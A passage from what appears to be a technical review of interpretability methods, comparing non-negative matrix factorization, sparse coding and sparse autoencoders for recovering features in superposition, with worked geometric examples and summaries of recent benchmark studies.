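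Three components can still fit the data exactly, but in only one way if each feature sometimes occurs alone. Inputs a and b are zero on neuron 3, so NMF needs two components without neuron 3 to build them. The remaining component must supply neuron 3 for both c and e. Since c is zero on neuron 1 and e is zero on neuron 2, this component can only be neuron 3 itself. The rest of c is then entirely on neuron 2 and the rest of e entirely on neuron 1, so the other two components are neurons 1 and 2.

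NMF with k = 3 and zero error must therefore return the neurons, each about 27 degrees from the nearest feature. The factorization is unique, but it doesn't recover the features. Donoho and Stodden prove a similar result for any number of dimensions d. If the data fill the ice-cream cone inside the positive orthant, the orthant is the only cone with d edges that fits around them.

With k well below d, as in the image classifiers, NMF can't return all the neurons and has to group them.

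### More components than neurons

With k = 4, the four features give an exact factorization. The three neuron directions plus any fourth non-negative direction also give one, because the fourth direction's score can stay at zero, and there are infinitely many choices for that direction. Many other four-edged cones also contain the data and lie within the non-negative orthant. Adding components therefore allows NMF to return the correct features, but doesn't make them more likely than the other solutions.

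Even the correct four directions leave some inputs ambiguous, because

a + c = b + e = (2, 2, 2)

An input with a and c active at value 1 is identical to one with b and e active at value 1, and any mixture of the two explanations fits equally well. This ambiguity can arise whenever there are more than d components, because they cannot be linearly independent. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) notes that finding the scores is an easy optimization problem once the components are known, but the solution need not be unique unless the components are linearly independent.

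In the example, the ambiguity is a minor problem if the features are sparse. Inputs with one active feature, or with two that are neighbours on the rectangle, have only one explanation. If each feature is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, then among inputs with any active feature, about one in 200 has both a and c active or both b and e active. The choice among exact sets of components is a more serious problem because it affects every input.

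### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

Hoyer made this choice depend on sparsity as well as error. His non-negative sparse coding minimizes

½ × squared error + λ × sum of all scores

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and every component has length 1. Without the fixed length, doubling the components and halving the scores would reduce the penalty without changing the fit.

The penalty distinguishes between the candidates in our example. The table gives the sum of the scores when only one feature is active, with value 1, and all components are scaled to length 1.

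| Components | Exact for all inputs? | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three neurons | Yes | 3.00 |
| Three neurons and (1, 1, 1) | Yes | 3.00 |
| a, b and c | No | 2.24 for a, b or c |
| a, b, c and e | Yes | 2.24 |

The sum can't be smaller than the length of the activation vector, here 2.24, and it equals that length only when a single component points along the vector. So if every input has one active feature, the four features are the best possible set of four components.

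Hoyer tested non-negative sparse coding on images of 3 × 3 pixels, built from ten features: six single bars (the three rows and three columns) and four double bars, each made of two adjacent rows or columns. With ten components, the method found all ten features. Plain NMF found the six single bars with k = 6, but not all of them with k = 10. Hoyer explains that six components already give zero error, since every double bar is the sum of two single ones, so further components cannot improve the fit. The penalty favours giving each double bar its own component, because reconstructing a double bar with pixel values of 1 takes a score of 2.45 on that component, but two scores of 1.73 (3.46 in total) on single bars.

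The test also shows that plain NMF can sometimes find more directions than the data have dimensions. The six single bars span only five dimensions, because the three rows add up to the same full square as the three columns. NMF could not use a separate component for each of the nine pixels, because it had only six components. NMF might also find more directions than dimensions in a layer whose activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons.

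A penalty on the scores can also favor components that are not features. Suppose the double bars were not features, but two adjacent single bars often appeared together. A component for the pair would still reduce the penalty, so an algorithm with spare components might add one. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a wider dictionary provides candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's features.

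The result also depends on which of the two factors is made sparse. In his 2004 paper, Hoyer replaced the penalty with a fixed level of sparseness that the user can impose on the components, the scores or both. His measure is 0 for a list of equal numbers and 1 for a list with a single non-zero entry. For the first set of faces, sparse components gave parts like those Lee and Seung had found, but sparse scores gave whole faces. For patches of natural images, plain NMF found round blobs, while a score sparseness of 0.85 produced edges and lines in various orientations. Superposition assumes sparse scores, meaning that each feature is active on few inputs. A feature may involve many neurons, so components that look like parts are not necessarily better estimates of the features.

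NMF with k greater than d and a penalty on the scores is a form of dictionary learning. Hoyer describes non-negative sparse coding as essentially a special case of sparse coding.

### The smallest cone

Another way to break the tie is to choose the smallest cone that contains all the data. In our example, this is the data cone itself, and its four edges are the four features if each feature sometimes occurs alone.

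The standard version of this idea measures the volume of a set of components by the determinant of HᵀH, where the columns of H are the components. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) states that minimizing this volume recovers the true components if each input's scores add up to 1 and are sufficiently scattered. But the theorem also requires k to equal the rank of the data. The determinant is zero for any set of more than d components, so it cannot distinguish one overcomplete dictionary from another. We would need a different measure, such as the area of the slice in our example.

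Tightness also reveals only features that are edges of the cone. A fifth feature (1, 1, 1), which is half of a + c, would lie inside the cone and leave its shape unchanged. Sparsity could still detect it, because an input with this feature alone needs a score of 1.73 if the feature has its own component, but scores totaling 2.24 if a and c represent it instead.

### Layers with negative activations

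NMF requires non-negative data, but neuron outputs in many transformers can be negative, as can the residual stream. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, can output values as low as about −0.17. In Llama and Gemma models, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative.

Non-negative activations, such as those in a ReLU layer, don't guarantee non-negative feature directions. One feature might lower the output of a neuron that another feature raises, and an NMF component can't represent that decrease. Non-negative directions also leave less room for superposition, because their overlaps can't be negative. If we make all the entries of random directions in 512 dimensions positive, their typical overlap rises from 0.044 to about 0.64. Features with non-negative directions can keep interference low only if most pairs of them share few neurons.

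Giving each neuron two channels, one for positive values and one for negative, makes signed data non-negative, as Hoyer did with image patches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space. Suppose one feature adds 1 to a neuron and another subtracts 1. Each feature alone puts a 1 in one of the neuron's channels, but when both are active they cancel, and both channels are zero. The split vector is then not the sum of the split features, so x = Wf no longer holds.

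Semi-NMF avoids the splitting by requiring only the scores to be non-negative, so the components can have entries of either sign. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) introduced it in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* for data with mixed signs. They motivated it as a relaxation of k-means clustering, where every score is 0 or 1. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative score, so a point can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

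This freedom makes the fit even less informative about the features. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that d + 1 components can fit any data in d dimensions exactly. For example, we can use the d neuron axes and a component equal to minus their sum. Adding the same amount to all d + 1 scores then leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so we can raise the scores until none is negative. In two dimensions, the vector (−0.3, 0.5) gets scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.3 on the components (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

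With fewer components, semi-NMF fits the data almost as well as uncentred PCA, which gives the smallest possible error for k directions. Gillis and Kumar show that the best semi-NMF with k components has an error no larger than that of the best unconstrained fit with k − 1. In a small example with two components, Ding and colleagues report an error of 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for the unconstrained fit. Gillis and Kumar also show that, for most non-negative data, the best semi-NMF and the best unconstrained fit with the same number of components have exactly equal errors. The semi-NMF components then normally span the same space as the leading components of uncentred PCA, so semi-NMF leaves out the same rare features that PCA does.

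In the colour example, non-negative combinations of the three directions, which are 120 degrees apart, cover the whole plane. If the three values vary freely, the data cone therefore has no edges to find, and any three directions that surround the origin fit the data exactly. A sparsity penalty can still pick out the correct directions when most inputs have one active feature, because only those directions describe each of those inputs with a single score.

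Researchers who apply semi-NMF to large models have added such conditions. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) penalizes the sum of the scores, on the grounds that only a few concepts should be present in any one sample. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026) apply semi-NMF to the neurons inside language models and look for components that each combine only a few neurons active together. That condition makes sense where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, but it would be arbitrary in the residual stream, whose coordinates have no built-in meaning.

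## What does an overcomplete dictionary add, and when is it enough?

Sparse coding learns more than d directions and rebuilds each activation vector from as few of them as possible. NMF with a sparsity penalty and more than d components is one version of this method. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s as a model of the visual cortex, and their 1997 paper set out the overcomplete case. Most interpretability researchers now use a simplified form of sparse coding, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

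### A larger dictionary and a nonlinear choice

Let the columns of Ŵ be the learned directions and let f̂ be the estimated feature values for one activation vector. Sparse coding looks for the Ŵ and f̂ that minimize, over the whole sample,

½ × |x − Ŵf̂|² + λ × sum of |f̂ᵢ|

The sum in the penalty is called the L1 norm of f̂. Klindt and colleagues alternate between two steps. Sparse inference finds the best f̂ for each activation vector while the directions stay fixed. Dictionary learning adjusts the directions, keeping their length at 1, while each f̂ stays fixed.

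Learning more than d directions lets every feature have its own direction, but reading those directions linearly would still mix the features, as the rank argument shows. Sparse inference avoids this by selecting which directions to use for each x. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) points out that the data are a linear function of the values, but the values are a nonlinear function of the data.

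A nonlinear choice among only d directions doesn't go far either, since splitting d axes by sign gives at most 2d detectors.

### Decoding three directions

The three feature directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees show what sparse inference adds, even when we know the directions exactly. We can project x onto each direction and keep the results as they are, or replace the negative ones with zero, as a ReLU does. We can also use non-negative L1 minimization, which finds the non-negative feature values with the smallest sum that rebuild x.

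| Active features | Correct values | Projections | After a ReLU | L1 minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference in the other two readings is negative, so the ReLU removes it. With features 1 and 2 active, each lowers the other's reading by a half. The ReLU correctly sets feature 3 to zero but leaves features 1 and 2 at half their true values.

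L1 minimization recovers the correct values in both cases. Because the three directions add up to zero, the values (1 + t, 1 + t, t) produce the same vector for every t ≥ 0. Their sum is 2 + 3t, which is smallest when t = 0. In general, L1 minimization returns each value minus the smallest of the three, whereas the best linear reading returned each value minus their average. L1 minimization is therefore exact whenever at least one feature is off, because the smallest value is then zero.

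Because x is zero both when all three features are equally active and when none is active, no method can tell the two cases apart.

The ban on negative values is essential here. Without it, setting f₃ to −1 also rebuilds w₁ + w₂, and L1 minimization returns this wrong answer because its penalty is 1 instead of 2.

### How many active features are too many?

Suppose that at most *a* features are active on any input. Two different lists of feature values then differ in at most 2*a* places, so they can produce the same *x* only if some set of 2*a* or fewer feature directions is linearly dependent. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark of *W* is greater than 2*a*, each activation vector therefore has only one explanation with at most *a* active features (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*).

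Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3, so the condition covers only one active feature. We could decode two because we also knew the values were non-negative. The spark is at most d + 1, since any d + 1 directions in d dimensions are dependent, and random directions reach this maximum. So in 512 dimensions, the condition allows up to 256 active features, however many features there are in total.

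A unique explanation can still be hard to find, because the number of possible sets of active features is astronomical. L1 minimization is a practical alternative, but it needs a stricter condition. The matrix W must roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse list of values. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, calls this the restricted isometry property. Random directions have it with high probability if

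d ≥ C × a × ln(n/a)

where C is a constant. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in simulations, recovery began to succeed at about C = 2. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, that would allow about 60 active features.

The number of dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery grows almost in proportion to a, while the number needed for linear recovery grows nearly with a². For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear. Both estimates leave out constant factors, but doubling the nonlinear estimate to allow for C = 2 would still leave it well below 4,096.

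### When do the data determine the dictionary?

Compressed sensing assumes we know W, but an interpretability researcher has to find it from the activation vectors alone. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same spark condition makes this possible, given enough varied data. Any dictionary of *n* directions that reconstructs each activation vector exactly from at most *a* of them must then consist of the true feature directions, up to order, sign and scale. A similar result holds for overcomplete ICA, which assumes that the features are independent.

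The geometry makes the result plausible. If only one feature is active at a time, all activation vectors lie on n lines, and one example of each feature is enough to find those lines. If two are active at a time, each vector lies on the plane spanned by their two directions. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only along w₁, so the feature directions are the lines where many planes cross.

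For larger a, the sample size in the theorem is enormous. Hillar and Sommer show that a + 1 random examples of every possible set of a features are sufficient. For 4,096 features with ten active, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ activation vectors. They say their sample sizes could be improved, and practical algorithms sometimes succeed with far fewer examples. In one simulation by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with 100 features and ten active, sparse coding found nearly the right solution from about 1,000 examples, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ under the theorem.

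Hillar and Sommer also describe a test on natural images. Sparse coding of small image patches normally yields Gabor functions, which look like short oriented stripes. When a random matrix first compresses each patch to half as many numbers, the learned directions look like noise, but correlating the learned values with the original patches recovers the stripes. A direction in a neural network layer is similarly hard to interpret by itself, and researchers learn what it represents from the inputs that activate it.

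The theorem has two demanding conditions. The dictionary must have the right number of directions, but researchers have to choose the number themselves. The reconstruction must also be exact. A good but imperfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the directions are right.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Researchers applied sparse coding to language representations before SAEs became common. Klindt and colleagues report that in a study by Faruqui and colleagues (2015), people picked out the unrelated word in a group 57 per cent of the time with raw word vectors and 71 per cent with sparse ones. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to the transformer BERT, using a single dictionary for all its layers. They found directions that distinguish senses of a word and others that detect repeated patterns, though their evidence was qualitative.

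Sparse coding is expensive for large models because it solves a separate optimization problem for every activation vector, and does so again whenever the dictionary changes. An SAE replaces this with a fixed formula, the encoder, and learns the encoder and the dictionary together:

encoder: f̂ = ReLU(R(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Ŵf̂ + b

loss: |x − x̂|² + λ × sum of the values in f̂

Here R is a matrix with one row for each learned feature, and b and c are lists of learned constants. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simpler design without b, in which R is the transpose of Ŵ. Each feature then has one direction, used both to detect it and to rebuild x. This did not reduce performance on the residual stream, but they saw some reduction on neuron activations inside the transformer's layers.

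An SAE encoder of the kind Cunningham and colleagues used does the same calculation as the first step of ISTA, a standard algorithm for sparse inference. ISTA starts with all values at zero. At each step it projects the part of x that it has not yet rebuilt onto every direction, adds the results to the current values, subtracts a small penalty and, if values cannot be negative, applies a ReLU. In the three-direction example with features 1 and 2 active and a negligible penalty, the SAE stops after the first step, which gives ½, ½, 0. ISTA continues to ¾, ¾, 0 and then ⅞, ⅞, 0, approaching the correct answer of 1, 1, 0.

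A better choice of R would not fix this. To read feature 1 correctly while feature 2 is active, we must project onto a vector perpendicular to w₂, namely (1, 0.58). While feature 3 is active, we need (1, −0.58) instead. The encoder has only one row for feature 1, so it cannot switch between the two vectors.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the problem is general. Suppose an encoder recovers every input with up to two active features. When only feature 1 is active, the reading of feature 2 before the ReLU must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it, and vice versa. When both are active, each feature's contribution is added to the other's reading and the ReLU no longer removes it, so it must be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so RW must be the identity matrix, which is impossible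 when n is greater than d.

O'Neill and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every activation vector. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem concerns exact recovery of all possible sparse inputs, however, and they acknowledge that a one-pass encoder can still be accurate on most inputs from a particular distribution.

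Shi and colleagues report an argument for a simple encoder that doesn't depend on speed. A network's next layer also begins with a linear map and a nonlinearity, so, on this view, it may be unable to use features that only an iterative algorithm can extract. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive because activations are themselves the product of many layers of computation. They gave an SAE an encoder with an extra hidden layer and applied it to a layer of GPT-2. Its features had a median score of 0.83 in an automated interpretability test, compared with about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and sparse coding. The test measured how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the features.

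The L1 penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. If one feature is active with value 1 and the SAE has its exact direction, the loss is smallest when the estimate is 1 − λ/2. Several newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest readings on each input. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets readings below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to rebuild x from smaller parts of the dictionary, which encourages them to represent common, general features first.

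### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers test recovery on synthetic data built from known features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did this in 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty can recover the features behind the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues object that the early tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes recovery easier.

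Newer tests use much higher ratios. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, as did *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used about 21. The last column of the table gives a rough guide to each setting's difficulty, using the compressed-sensing formula with C = 2.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Average number active | Dimensions needed if C = 2 |
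|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 47 | 10 | 46 |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | 43 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 420 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 203 |

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a new training method called GBA recovered nearly all 4,096 features when only three were active at a time. This agrees with *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which finds that SAEs generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse.

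Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE with exactly as many directions as features. Following Sharkey and colleagues, they measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. All three still explained roughly 70 per cent of the variance.

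The setting probably has too few dimensions for L1 minimization to decode the values. But the TopK SAE succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three failed for a different reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. Good reconstruction did not indicate that an SAE had found the features.

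In a second version, a few features were common and most were rare, as in real models. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. PCA or ICA could have recovered at most 100 of the 3,200 directions, or 3 per cent. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore recover far more features than PCA or ICA, but SAEs also tend to miss the rare ones.

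### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder estimates their values poorly. In the smallest test in the table, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding did about 10 per cent better than the SAE at both finding the directions and estimating the values.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two causes by swapping one part at a time. They used FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, and measured success by matching each true feature to a learned one and averaging the correlations. They also tested the methods on new combinations of features. For example, the training data might include features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An encoder that learned to use feature 2 as a sign of feature 1 would make mistakes on the new combination.

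With the true dictionary, FISTA decoded the new combinations almost perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. (The paper reports a correlation of at least 0.95 in its results section but at least 0.83 in its conclusion.) With an SAE's dictionary, FISTA barely outperformed the SAE's own encoder, because the directions were substantially wrong. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary worked well up to about 500 features, but its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000. More training data helped sparse coding but did not close the gap for SAEs. In these tests, finding the directions was a bigger problem than decoding with them, and neither SAEs nor sparse coding solved it at scale.

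On real activations, the advantage of sparse coding was small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on features from the language model Gemma-2-2B for eight text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with sparse coding, 94.6 per cent with a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. None of these tasks involved withheld combinations, where the simulations had shown the largest differences.

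Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their synthetic data more realistic. Some features tend to occur together, and a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a general one such as "dog" is. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 directions for 16,384 features, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well. This makes an SAE more likely to combine several features in one direction.

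They treated each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best and calculated its F1 score, which is 1 if there are no misses or false alarms. The best SAEs, the Matryoshka ones, reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout with a cutoff was therefore enough to detect thousands of features in 768 dimensions when the directions were learned from labels.

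The benchmark also included an SAE that picks directions one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of x not yet reconstructed. This more powerful inference method gave the best reconstructions but poor features. With fewer dimensions, and so more interference, its reconstructions improved while its features became worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it exploited chance overlaps between directions. A better encoder helps when the dictionary is right, but during training it can also produce good reconstructions from a wrong dictionary.

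*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports another negative result on synthetic data but does not claim that recovery is impossible. According to sparse coding theory, the features are recoverable in principle, so such results measure how far trained SAEs fall short of recovering them.

### The structure in the error

SAEs trained on real models don't rebuild the activation vectors perfectly. We could ignore the error x − x̂ if it were only random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activation vectors.

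Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from x. On new data, it explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A separate linear formula explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Weakened feature values could make the error predictable in this way, but they checked that this was not the main cause. Larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

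Missing features would also make the error partly predictable, because each contributes to x along a fixed direction. A larger dictionary should reduce this predictable part, and it does. In the middle layers studied, the part that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the average number of active features stayed the same. If this trend continues, making SAEs larger will not remove this unpredictable part.

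When Engels and colleagues inserted this remaining error into the model's computation, its predictions worsened in proportion to the size of the error. New SAEs trained on the remaining error had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. Replacing the one-pass encoder with an iterative method reduced the remaining error only slightly, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.

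The error on a real model may arise because activations contain something other than a sparse sum of fixed directions, such as a dense component, which no dictionary of this kind would represent well. But SAEs also fail on synthetic benchmarks where the data are exactly such a sum, so some or all of the error may come from training that failed to find the right dictionary.

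## How do we know that features outnumber dimensions?

The case against PCA, ICA and NMF depends on the number of features, n, being greater than the number of dimensions, d. If n is not greater than d, a linear method such as ICA may be enough to recover the features. Nobody can observe n directly, and some of the evidence usually given for a large n is equally consistent with a small one.

### A rotated basis

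A rotated basis can make neurons polysemantic without superposition, as in the layer with two neurons. A model 10,000 dimensions wide might represent only ten of the millions of properties its inputs have, and its neurons could still respond to mixtures of those ten.

The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which creates an incentive for training to align features with neurons, but this incentive may be weak. When features are sparse, two that share a neuron are rarely active together, so the overlap seldom causes an error, and noise in training can outweigh the benefit of removing it. There is no such incentive in the residual stream.

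Mixing can also be useful. A ReLU layer can multiply two numbers p and q by means of the identity

pq = (p + q)²/4 − (p − q)²/4

if its neurons approximate each square with straight segments. Every neuron then depends on both p and q, although the layer handles only two quantities. And a neuron may follow a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. The entropy of a gas rises when the gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so a neuron that tracked entropy would puzzle anyone who hadn't studied thermodynamics.

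The last two explanations don't explain why a neuron would respond to both academic citations and Korean text, but a rotated basis could. We therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on individual neurons.

### Counting what a model knows

A model can distinguish many things with few features, so counting what it distinguishes doesn't show that its features outnumber its dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream. It can take as input and predict 50,257 different tokens, and it encodes facts about many people and places. But sixteen yes-or-no properties have 65,536 combinations, enough to give every token its own code. If each property is +1 or −1 along its own axis, a linear readout can even pick out the right token, which scores 16 while every other token scores at most 14.

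The count is therefore evidence for superposition only if each item has its own direction. Sparsity distinguishes the two cases, because superposition requires most features to be zero on any given token, while every property in the sixteen-property code is non-zero on every token.

### Are activations sparse sums?

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested for sparsity directly in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They applied sparse coding and then calculated a "normalized loss", which is roughly the sum of the estimated feature values divided by the largest of them, plus a penalty for reconstruction error. This loss should be about 5 for a vector made of five equally strong features.

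The first test of the measure used synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. The measure tracked the true number of active features, weighted by their strength, up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also distinguished sparse sums from three kinds of control data: Gaussian vectors, Gaussian vectors rescaled to have heavy-tailed lengths, and vectors whose coordinates were each +1 or −1 at random. The last control is a dense code like the one with sixteen properties.

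Deng and colleagues tested token embeddings from BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. All had a much lower normalized loss than Gaussian data, and the sparse codes explained over 90 per cent of the variance. In GPT-2, the vector for "season" split into directions for television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time. They also ran four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia and found that every layer was sparse by the same measure, with the first and last layers the sparsest.

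These results are evidence against a dense code but not against a rotated basis, because none of the controls had d sparse features in d dimensions. A dictionary of 8d directions would also describe such features using only a few directions at a time. The measure also depends little on dictionary size. Doubling the dictionary from 2,048 to 4,096 directions gave very similar results on the synthetic data, so the measure is reliable for sparsity but nearly useless for estimating n.

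A more direct test is to start with a dictionary that has one unit per dimension and check whether adding units helps. A unit here is one hidden neuron of an SAE together with its learned direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 units, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error.

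Adding a unit from the 1,536-unit SAE to the 768-unit SAE tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error if the unit's cosine similarity to every existing unit was below 0.7. Adding more similar units tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure in steps up to 12,288 units, and adding the dissimilar, "novel" units reduced the error on average at every step.

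A rotated basis could explain the gain from the first doubling, since SAE values cannot be negative and a feature that takes both signs needs two units. But such a basis would need at most 1,536 units, so gains beyond that size are better evidence that 768 directions are too few. A small SAE may also have missed information because it trained badly.

### Tens of thousands of described units

The most familiar evidence comes from SAEs with far more units than the layer they are trained on has dimensions. If each of an SAE's 65,536 units detects something different, a layer with 2,304 dimensions would seem to hold many more features than dimensions. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate and distinct the units' descriptions are.

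In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sampled over 28,000 units from more than 600 SAEs. A language model wrote a description of each unit. A language model then used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activated the unit. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Accuracy averaged 61.8 per cent for the quarter of units that contribute most to the total activation and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Most descriptions therefore contain some correct information about their units, but they are far from complete.

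*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) reports weaker results for a 65,536-unit SAE on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. Given a unit's description, a small language model chose the matching text from five snippets 37 to 47 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. All the snippets came from school mathematics problems, which may have made them hard to tell apart.

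A more basic difficulty is that an SAE returns as many units as the researcher requests. Counting only the active units may not reveal n either. Zhang and Wang explain that an SAE can use spare units to represent nearly the same direction in different contexts, which they call feature sharding. This keeps the code sparse and leaves fewer units inactive.

In an SAE with about 65,000 units trained on Pythia-160M, one unit responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by a similar amount. The two units would receive different descriptions despite having much the same effect.

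Duplicate units inflate the count, but they probably can't explain the whole excess. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so each direction would need about 85 near-copies to account for all the units. Two units with a cosine similarity of 0.74 are also 42 degrees apart, so they may not be duplicates.

### Interpretable units in untrained networks

If interpretable units are evidence of learned features, an SAE trained on a network with random weights should yield few interpretable units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 64 units per dimension on the trained models, on versions with randomized weights, and on a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

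A language model described each of 100 units sampled per SAE, then judged from the description whether highlighted tokens activated the unit. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

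The randomized models' units were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth, so their units mostly detected one token or a few.

This makes an untrained network one of the clearest cases of n exceeding d. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while the largest model in the experiment has only 4,096 dimensions. Random embeddings have no shared structure, so each token's identity is a feature with its own direction, and exactly one of these features is active at each position. A linear map M preserves this arrangement, because if x = Wf, then Mx = (MW)f. PCA and ICA would therefore have too few components for these features.

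The experiment therefore weakens a different claim, that thousands of interpretable units prove that *training* created thousands of features. It also casts some doubt on sparsity as evidence. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network, SAEs could encode the output almost as sparsely for Gaussian inputs as for inputs made of sparse features. Some of the sparsity in a later layer may therefore come from the architecture. Deng and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they compared BERT with artificial distributions rather than with an untrained BERT.

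Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They cite work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

### Splitting, composition and the meaning of n

Larger SAEs often split a unit into narrower ones, and there may be no natural place to stop. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a unit for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) became three units in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with 65,000 units preserved the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with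 16,000 at the same sparsity, and suggested splitting as one possible cause.

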